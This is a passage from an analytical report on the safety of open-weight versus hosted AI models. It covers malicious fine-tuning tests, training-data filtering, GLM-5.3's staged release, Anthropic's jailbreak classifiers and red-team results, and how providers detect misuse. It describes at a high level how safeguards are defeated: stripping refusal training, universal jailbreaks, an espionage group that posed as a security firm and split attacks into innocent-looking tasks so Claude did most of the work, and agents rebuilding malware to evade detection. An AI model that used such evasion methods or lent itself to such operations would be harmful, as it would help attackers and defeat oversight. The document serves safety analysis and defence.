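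The other reply is that defences can improve too. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 says that better defences and a more resilient society could keep the added risk low even as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience their main answer to catastrophic risks in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. But the institute's follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, warns that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience may be forced into restrictions that cost more and work less well.

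## The view that the loss can be made up for before release

Some developers and researchers accept that nobody can control a model after its weights are public, but still want to release it. Because they expect to have no monitoring, bans or patches, they try to do equivalent work before release. They set a stricter limit on how dangerous a model may be, test what it can do after a skilled attacker has altered it, keep dangerous material out of its training data, and widen access in stages.

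The fullest statement of this position is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety. It adapts an earlier framework that Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab wrote for advanced models in general. For models of intermediate danger, the earlier framework relies on identity checks, limits on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy it. Concordia AI and Z.AI conclude that none of these controls are available for open weights, because each requires the developer to control the interface between the user and the model.

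### Four dimensions and three zones

The framework asks a developer to consider four dimensions before release:

- **Deployment environment** is the setting in which the model runs, including any oversight there. For open weights this could be a hospital, a bank or a server that nobody supervises.
- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. The people range from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to groups with a developer's resources. Skilled groups matter even if they are few, because they can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for everyone else.
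- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do that makes a given harm possible. A hosted model's developer can judge the system as it will run, with its safeguards on. An open-weight developer has to judge the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights through further training.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example by screening DNA orders.

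The risk a release creates depends on environment, threat source and capability, and a society's resilience determines how much of that risk it can absorb. The same weights can therefore be acceptable in a hosted service but not as a download.

Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend an overall judgement and offer no formula for combining the dimensions. Two developers could honestly reach different answers about the same model, and whoever makes the judgement usually has a commercial reason to release it. Resilience is especially hard to judge for a downloadable model, because countries with strong defences and countries with hardly any can obtain the same file.

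The judgement puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that others have uncensored or retrained for harm, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, such as releasing in stages, restricting access to vetted researchers, or hosting the model while deciding about the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a developer moves a model to the red zone after release, any response has to come from hosting platforms and the rest of society.

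Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. A closed developer can sell a yellow-zone model and rely on its controls, but most of an open-weight developer's options amount to not publishing the weights yet. So for the more dangerous models, this position is close to the view that the loss is serious.

### Attacking the model first

OpenAI ran the best-known worst-case test in 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, and described it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. To simulate an attacker, its researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, then trained it for harmful use in biology and hacking. They called this process malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they rewarded the model for good answers on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they had it practise on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the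 solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

The altered model still did worse in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI went ahead with the release.

According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models did about as well, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. These results are reassuring about what gpt-oss added, but much less so about how capable downloadable models had become.

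An ordinary test shows the least a model can do. An attack like OpenAI's gives a better idea of the most it can do, but still covers only the attacks someone thought to try. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken a model's safety, including merging it with another model, compressing it and deleting parts of it. They add that nobody yet knows which combinations a thorough test needs to include.

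### Leaving the knowledge out

A worst-case test measures the danger but doesn't reduce it. More refusal training adds little, because attackers can remove it. The framework cites research in which the model itself wrote the harmful examples used to retrain it. Researchers have also tried to make trained models forget dangerous subjects. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked these methods, the best ones withstood only several hundred steps of further training.

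Developers can act earlier by filtering a subject out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They then attacked the filtered models by training them on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments). The filtered models resisted these attacks more than ten times as well as models with existing protections added after training, and showed no loss of ability on unrelated tasks. The filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

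The protection failed when the researchers put a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer in the prompt. Anyone running a model locally can attach a search tool that supplies such documents automatically. One of the forgetting methods blocked this, until further training undid the protection. Casper and colleagues know of no safeguard that stops an attacker who both retrains the model and gives it documents.

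A model that lacks knowledge of biology may still be worse at finding the right documents, just as laypeople search less well than experts. Casper and colleagues knew of no one who had tested this in large models when they wrote. They also point out that an attack of several thousand training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so an attacker's main obstacle might be collecting the training text.

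How well filtering works also depends on how the developer does it. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's own researchers found the filter on gpt-oss's training data ineffective. In the studies Casper and colleagues reviewed, filtering worked best when it removed an entire scientific field, and had little effect on narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

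### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI chose to train GLM-5.3 on data and practice environments for finding software vulnerabilities, according to its documentation page, *GLM-5.3*. The company expected this to make the model better at finding flaws, but the model also learned to plan complete attacks, sooner than Z.AI had anticipated. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit real vulnerabilities, it scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

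Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It opened its API on August 19, according to *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* from the Chinese business site 钛媒体. Z.AI released the weights on August 28. Li Zixuan of Z.AI said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation before publishing them, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

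eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. Concordia AI co-wrote the framework with Z.AI, so Wagner is not a neutral observer.

The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, in which security partners got access first, then a wider group, and the weights were released only after the evaluations were complete. It cites Z.AI's post of August 14, published two weeks before the weights, so it shows only what the company planned. Li's later statement is better evidence that the evaluation took place. The documentation page and the model card, also titled *GLM-5.3*, both report capability scores in detail, but neither gives results from the evaluation or from any attempt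 to tamper with the model. Readers can't tell from these documents what finding would have led Z.AI to withhold the weights.

Z.AI said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks (ChinaTechNews, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Only the training is certain to come with a downloaded copy, and it seems to have been weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, so an independent replication would be valuable.

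The announced delay also covered only the larger model, GLM-5.3. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that Z.AI had already published the weights of a smaller relative, GLM-5.3-Flash, by August 27. By September 2, Flash had 441,348 downloads and GLM-5.3 had 94,403, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

GLM-5.3's size limits who can run it privately. It has 753 billion parameters, far too many for a laptop, and Concordia AI and Z.AI expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. But compressing the weights makes the model easier to run, and the model card lists 37 compressed versions.

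### What other developers document

Even a two-week delay was unusual by 2025 standards. Casper and colleagues looked at organisations that released a general-purpose model that year and selected the ten whose models had the most downloads from Hugging Face. They checked whether the technical reports for each organisation's most popular model family mentioned five kinds of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Families whose reports mention it, out of ten |
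|---|---|
| Curating training data for safety | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Staged deployment | 0 |
| Tracing copies and derivatives | 0 |

Even the count of six is generous, because some of those reports describe safety examples added late in training, and tampering can undo these more easily than filtering at the start. The ten included Z.AI's GLM-4.5, whose report mentioned none of the five. Among the image and video generators that people often use for deepfakes, only the reports on FLUX and Wan mentioned curating data for safety.

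Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may have taken a measure without reporting it. But an undocumented test is of little use to an outsider deciding whether to trust a release. The survey also predates GLM-5.3, and it shows how rarely developers reported these measures in 2025, not how well they work.

### What testing before release can't cover

The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes this as a warning to open-weight developers in particular.

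GLM-5.3 shows how an estimate can go out of date. Z.AI built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvements came from further training. GLM-5.2 was already an open-weight model, so anyone with similar skill and computing power could have tried the same thing. In two hours, GLM-5.2 completed 29 tasks on ExploitGym, another hacking test, and GLM-5.3 completed 105. A test of GLM-5.2 as released would have badly understated how capable further training could make it. A worst-case test might have come closer, but the gains surprised even Z.AI, which trained both models.

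Supporters of this position reasonably reply that a cautious limit leaves room for error. If a developer releases only models that are far below the dangerous level, later improvements may not matter. But when one round of training can more than triple a score, the margin has to be very wide, which means withholding many models that would have been harmless. The framework doesn't specify how wide the margin should be. It also allows simpler tests for models well behind the closed frontier, which moves as closed models improve.

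Unforeseen uses are harder to prepare for. A developer can filter out only the subjects it expects to be dangerous, and researchers can't yet predict which abilities a model will acquire from a given body of text. Staged release helps because real users try things that testers don't. Casper and colleagues suggest that, before releasing the weights, a developer could let users retrain the model on its servers with few restrictions, to see what they attempt. But someone planning misuse can avoid being seen by waiting for the weights. For GLM-5.3, Z.AI had announced a wait of two weeks.

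Concordia AI and Z.AI can recommend only indirect ways of learning about misuse after a model's release. Developers can watch public sites for altered versions of their models, share warnings with one another, and study abuse of comparable hosted models to infer what people may be doing with downloaded ones. This last method depends on other companies continuing to host and monitor their own models.

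## How much of a closed model's safety rests on provider controls

Developers' own safety documents suggest that, at least for the gravest kinds of misuse, a hosted model's safety depends largely on the provider's controls rather than on refusal training. A developer that published the weights would therefore give up much of the protection against such misuse, even though every downloaded copy starts out with the same training.

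### The case for serving a dangerous model

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter rules called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company wrote these rules for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains why the company thought it could safely offer such a model to the public.

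The argument is that an amateur would take weeks or months to make a weapon of this kind, and would have to ask the model dozens of questions along the way and get accurate, detailed answers to most of them. That would require a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly every question in a subject, rather than one that works once or garbles the answers. Anthropic therefore claims that its safeguards make good universal jailbreaks hard to find and that it can notice and close the ones people do find, but it doesn't claim to block every harmful answer. It expected a publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

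Refusal training plays a small part in this argument. Anthropic writes that universal jailbreaks capable of defeating refusals were already public for most AI models, so without further protection an attacker would have a fairly easy time. Of the safeguards it describes, refusal training is also the only one in the weights. The others belong to the service:

- filters that check requests and answers as they pass;
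- slower and more accurate filters that search stored conversations for jailbreaks;
- vetting of customers whom the company exempts from the filters;
- rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for people who report universal jailbreaks;
- contractors who watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials;
- retraining of the filters after a new jailbreak, often within ten days.

The developer of an open-weight model could still pay for reports and watch the forums, but it would have no filter on other people's machines to repair.

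Anthropic also considers the theft of model weights. The thief would have a private model without the ASL-3 safeguards and could pass it on to others. Anthropic responds that its security makes theft unlikely, but it offers no second defence inside the model. In a footnote, Anthropic says it would treat a failure of its output filters that let harmful answers out as somewhat worse than a universal jailbreak in circulation. A downloaded copy permanently lacks the provider's filters, so its harmful answers would always get out.

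### One model, two sets of safeguards

In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic announced two forms of the same model with different safeguards, which makes it easier to see how much its controls contribute. Anyone could use Fable 5, but when its filters detected certain topics, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards lifted, and at first only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

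In Anthropic's hacking tests, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. Fable 5's filters therefore reduced the hacking ability available to users by roughly one model generation. That is probably the most they can do, because anyone who gets past them has Mythos-level help again. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

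A system card is a developer's report on a new model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic still released Fable 5.1 to the public, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, but offered direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations. It had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. When version 5.2 followed in November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) said the company can offer Fable to everyone because of its safeguards.

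Had Anthropic published the weights instead, everyone would have received something closer to Mythos than to Fable.

OpenAI also depends on filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI runs a quick check for whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject such as biology, and sends only those conversations to a filter that uses more compute. The company has also warned businesses that gpt-oss may need extra safeguards to match its hosted models, which suggests that the hosted models rely on such safeguards.

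### Thousands of hours of attacks

The most detailed public measurements of such filters come from Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of what the filter should block and allow. Language models use the list to generate many example conversations, and the researchers train the filters on those.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first built a prototype and invited 405 people to attack it. About 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons for a reward of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, though some harmful information got out. But the prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

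The same researchers then built a version of the filters that needed less computing power and blocked fewer harmless requests, and tested it with automated attacks about chemical weapons. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a model that relied on refusal training alone, and less than 5% of the time when the filters were added.

The 2026 successor evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it. It also uses a probe, a filter that needs very little compute and runs on the numbers the main model produces internally as it writes. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger filter. A probe depends on one model's inner workings, but it is still a provider control because whoever runs the model decides whether to run the probe.

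| | Prototype | 2025 version | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | People, over 3,000 hours | Automated attacks | People, about 1,736 hours |
| Result | No report answered all ten questions at half detail | Success fell from 86% to under 5% | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters | 0.05% |
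| Computing | Filters built from the same model they guarded | 23.7% on top of the model's own | About 3.5% of what the previous generation of filters used |

The drop in cost is the clearest improvement, and it is harder to tell how much tougher the filters became. Cunningham and colleagues count a weakness as serious if it yields usable answers to more than five of eight test questions. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older filters and one in 198,000 attempts on the new ones. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up three or four. This is encouraging, but if the new filters were no better than the old, attackers would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

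People have also found universal jailbreaks for filters of this kind. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier version, 339 people got past the filters on the first question, and four of them did so on all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the reward programme also broke an intermediate version of the 2026 system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

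Attacks that get past a provider's filters tend to make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 during a hard science test, its score fell from 74% to 49% under one and to 32% under the other, because the methods used to hide from a filter also make the model worse at reasoning. Counting only blocked requests misses this effect. Someone running a model locally has no filter to hide from, so once the refusals are removed, they can ask the question plainly.

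Anthropic built the filters, ran most of these tests and sells the product, so the results need outside confirmation. Government testers in Britain and the United States have attacked versions of the 2026 system, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report the testers' results separately.

### Multiplying the layers

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people send a hosted model 1,000 harmful requests. Refusal training stops 90% of them, and filters stop 95% of the remaining 100, so 5 get through. Without the filters, all 100 would get through, twenty times as many. If someone also removed the refusal training, as anyone with the weights can, nearly all 1,000 would get through.

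The filters are more important than they look from a simple count, in which they stop 95 requests and the refusals stop 900. The 900 are probably the blunt and half-hearted requests. The requests that reach the filters come disproportionately from people who know how to phrase them to avoid a refusal, and these are the people a safeguard most needs to stop.

The example assumes that we know how well the filters do on the requests that refusals miss. Usually a developer measures each layer separately, and then it is tempting to multiply the results. If refusals alone let 10% through and filters alone let 5% through, the product is 0.5%, or 5 requests in 1,000. That is correct only if the two layers fail on unrelated requests. In general,

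P(passes both) = P(passes refusals) × P(passes filters, given that it passed refusals),

and the last term can be much larger than 5%. Filters that miss 50 requests in 1,000 might miss exactly the kind of request that refusals also miss. Then 50 get through both layers, not 5, and taking the filters away only doubles the number. So someone who assumes independent layers will overrate the safety of the hosted model and may also overrate how much of it the filters provide.

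Sharma and colleagues measured how much each safeguard contributed, using a sample of prompts from their human attackers. A version of the model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts. Refusal training lowered that rate only to about 14%. Adding a filter on requests reduced it to 2%, and adding another on answers reduced it to 0.5%.

In this sample, refusal training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, far below the 90% in the invented example. The two filters together stopped about 96% of the rest. Refusal training stopped so few because the attackers had written their prompts to get past a guarded model. The starting figure of 16% is low for a similar reason. Sharma and colleagues think that attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards, so that even a model that refused nothing often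 gave them little of use. The 96% therefore leaves out some of the filters' effect.

Filters can also share blind spots, so a second filter helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues compared how the probe and two text filters, one larger than the other, scored the same jailbreak attempts. The two text filters' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger filter's. Pairing the probe with the larger filter worked better than pairing the two text filters, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run.

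Ordinary software faults can also make layers fail together. During the prototype test, one report appeared to show a universal jailbreak. The cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending users a little more of the answer after the filter had flagged it.

The same problem of independence arises when an attacker needs answers to many steps. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers in a ten-step project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But a universal jailbreak that works on one step will probably work on the next, so the chance of getting all ten could be close to the chance of finding the jailbreak. This is why Anthropic's argument focuses so heavily on universal jailbreaks.

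### A release that waited for better filters

Developers' decisions are some evidence of what they think their models' safety rests on. Amodei (November 2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. He also disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes his reason, that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

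Anthropic delayed launching new models because its filters weren't good enough, even though it could still ban users and train the models to refuse harmful requests. It probably wouldn't have done so if it thought the filters added little to safety.

Fear of misuse may not be the whole explanation. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), a jailbreak of Fable 5 had prompted US export controls earlier in the year, and the model came back with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had good commercial reasons to avoid a repeat. On either explanation, the company made public release depend on the filters. An open-weights developer that reached the same judgement about its own model would gain nothing by waiting for better filters, since they wouldn't bind the people who downloaded it.

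### From lost protection to actual harm

All this is fairly strong evidence that a careful developer's most dangerous models depend on controls that a downloaded copy lacks. It does not by itself show that publishing such a model causes a great deal of harm, because the tests count only the answers that got through. Estimating harm also requires knowing how many people would try to misuse the model, whether the answers would be enough for them, and what they could have used instead.

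Anthropic acknowledged part of this gap in 2025. Its safeguards report calls the possibility of AI helping individuals make and use these weapons uncertain and "not yet empirically established". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that the company hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed the new protections. Because it couldn't rule out the need, it switched them on as a precaution and said it might switch them off again. The 2026 judgements about Mythos are considerably more worrying, but they also concern what a model could help someone do.

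The safeguards report uses a pre-AI baseline, the tools attackers had in 2023, so it doesn't measure what one more open release adds. A hosted model's filters could block a great deal of harmful help even if publishing its weights would add little to what attackers can already get from downloadable models. This doesn't hold for a model well ahead of every downloadable one, as Mythos 5 appeared to be in hacking.

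The filters are also narrow. Those on Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons, and Fable's strongest safeguards concern biology and cybersecurity. Even in cybersecurity, Anthropic publishes a list of harms that Fable 5's classifiers are not designed to prevent, and Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. When a provider already allows a request, running a model locally does not help a person avoid a filter.

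These experiments don't measure phishing, scams or other everyday fraud, where the text often doesn't reveal the intent. To protect against that kind of misuse, a hosted service has to rely mostly on monitoring what an account does over time.

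## What providers detect, and how

In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to pose as people on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks, over 4,700 invented characters chatted with at least 25,000 real users. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged for extra messages. A filter that reads one exchange at a time would struggle to catch this because, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and nothing in any exchange revealed the charges or the deception.

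To find such an operation, a provider has to look at many conversations together and work out which accounts belong to the same operator.

### Grouping similar conversations

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns of use that nobody had thought to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation's topic. Clio also records simple facts, such as the language and the number of messages.
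2. Another model turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the conversations into k groups, or clusters. It starts with k trial centres, assigns every conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. A language model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and summary.
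5. Clio gathers thousands of clusters into a few dozen broad categories, which an analyst can explore on a map. The analyst might colour the map by how often Claude refused, for example.

When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, the tool discards clusters that come from only a few accounts or contain private information. For safety work, Anthropic switches off both protections so a few authorised staff can trace a suspicious cluster to the accounts behind it.

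In one such cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that one network was running the accounts to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually close an account for one such violation, but it removed these because they were acting together. Several of the operations Clio uncovered had varied their text enough to escape a search for matching phrases, but Clio still grouped their conversations because it compares meanings.

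Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. However, the test covered only sorting by topic, and the artificial users weren't trying to hide what they were doing.

Clio is poorly suited to detecting rare misuse because it finds patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it could miss a single extreme case, and that it can't be used to prove a kind of misuse is absent. It therefore helps more against spam and fraud than against a lone person seeking help with a weapon. Anthropic also excludes some business customers with zero data retention from Clio's safety runs.

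### Deciding which accounts to investigate

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes ARiES, a score from 0 to 100 that Anthropic developed to rank hackers. The score combines the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the actual or potential impact. Anthropic calculates it from the person's activity across its chatbot, coding tool and API, along with classifier results and outside intelligence.

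The score adds its components, whereas a traditional formula for cyber risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact. Suppose a user has built working malware, but there is no sign of a victim yet. With invented numbers, the user might score 0.9 out of 1 for threat, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact. Multiplying these gives zero, which drops the user from the list, while averaging them gives 0.6, which keeps the user on it. The drawback is that the score only ranks how worrying the activity is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

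People who misuse models often spread their work over several accounts, so investigators also look for things the accounts share. One person in rural Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. When Anthropic investigated a Chinese operation that monitored dissidents, it found a second group of accounts through infrastructure they shared with the first. OpenAI uses similar clues, and its *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account whose registered email address had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

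These links can mislead. Anthropic traced one account to a reseller forwarding requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, so the account's history mixed different people's work. Some hackers use API keys stolen from legitimate customers, which makes their traffic look like those customers' own.

Other clues come from outside the company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside its own detection tools. Two of the nine political influence cases in the September 2026 report began with a tip. The research project All Eyes on Wagner pointed Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI warned it about fake grassroots posts in Kenya. Anthropic found the other seven itself, which is a respectable share, but the two tips show that outsiders sometimes know about misuse before the provider does.

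A person still has to interpret the clues. In May 2026 an Anthropic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The applicant's link to a military institute prompted investigators to look further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service, partly through a zero-retention service that hid the content. A blocked request can therefore give investigators a lead, which is an advantage a hosted filter has over the same filter on a user's laptop.

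### The 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues applied the ARiES score to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They selected accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, so the sample was neither complete nor random. They summarised each account's activity and drew 13,873 observations of particular methods from the summaries.

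Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 560 of them (67%) used it to help develop malware. Only 54 used it to move through a network after breaking in, but they were rated more dangerous, with a mean score of 56.4 compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that hackers' use of AI is becoming riskier, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

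The sample contained about 50 riskier accounts for every 100 low-risk ones in the first half of the year, and about 128 in the second half. Even if the real mix of hackers never changed, better detection could produce these figures by making a riskier account about two and a half times as likely to enter the sample, relative to a low-risk one. That would be a big improvement in six months, but Anthropic did expand its cyber classifiers after discovering a major espionage campaign in September 2025, about halfway through the study. The selection rule may also have contributed, because a more thorough investigation turns up more detail, which makes an account more likely to qualify for the study and perhaps to score highly for impact.

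As evidence that the rise is real, Guru and colleagues note that hackers' requests for help finding user accounts inside a network became more common, and requests for help with phishing less so. This suggests that more hackers were using Claude during live attacks, but detectors that had become better at spotting live attacks would produce the same shift. The rise is probably partly real, but the study can't separate the two causes or show how many people misuse AI for hacking overall.

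The number of different methods an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (r = 0.27). The one actor who scored 100 used 30 methods, and several low-risk actors used more. That actor stood out for the automation that joined the methods together.

### A Chinese espionage campaign

That actor was a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

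Refusal training failed because the operators told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. They also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work.

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025. It says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained, with thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, warned affected organisations where appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Anthropic then improved its cyber classifiers and disclosed the case in November.

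By the time Anthropic noticed, the group had already broken into a handful of its targets and taken private data. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. Banning a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network, so the warning may have helped these victims more than the ban did. If the group had run a local model, the victims would have had to discover the intrusion themselves or hear of it from someone else.

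Most of this account relies on Anthropic's own statements. Anthropic first put the attack's speed at thousands of requests per second, then corrected that description the day after the announcement. Outsiders without the logs could hardly have checked either figure.

### A Russian espionage group

In a September 2026 report, Anthropic links a group it calls GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. GTG-20006 planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies, defence companies and makers of drone parts.

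Anthropic could see nearly the whole operation because the group used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting what it stole. AI agents also checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it evaded them. People stepped in mostly to adjust the automated routines.

The group took email records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a North African government agency. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering the design.

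Anthropic says it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. It doesn't say when it first noticed the group or how it detected it. Readers therefore can't tell whether Anthropic caught the operation quickly or after months of theft, though the scale of the losses suggests it wasn't quick.

### An advertising agency with 70 newsrooms

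Espionage groups have to keep using the model while they steal. In political influence work, the harm comes after the text leaves the model.

In Anthropic's next case, operators at LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, used Claude to write articles for about 70 fake news sites and to rewrite real journalists' stories with a political slant. Sometimes they slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Each site had invented reporters and its own X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles. The sites covered countries including the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Their politics seemed to depend on who was paying, though Anthropic could not identify the customers.

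On Claude, all this looked like one account repeatedly asking for articles in the same rigid format. The sites looked independent, but they shared hosting that investigators could tie to that account, and on September 11, 2025, they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Anthropic found the account during a wider investigation of influence operations in the region. It banned the account and the organisation, built new detectors based on the network's patterns of activity, and published a sample of the sites so that other companies could act.

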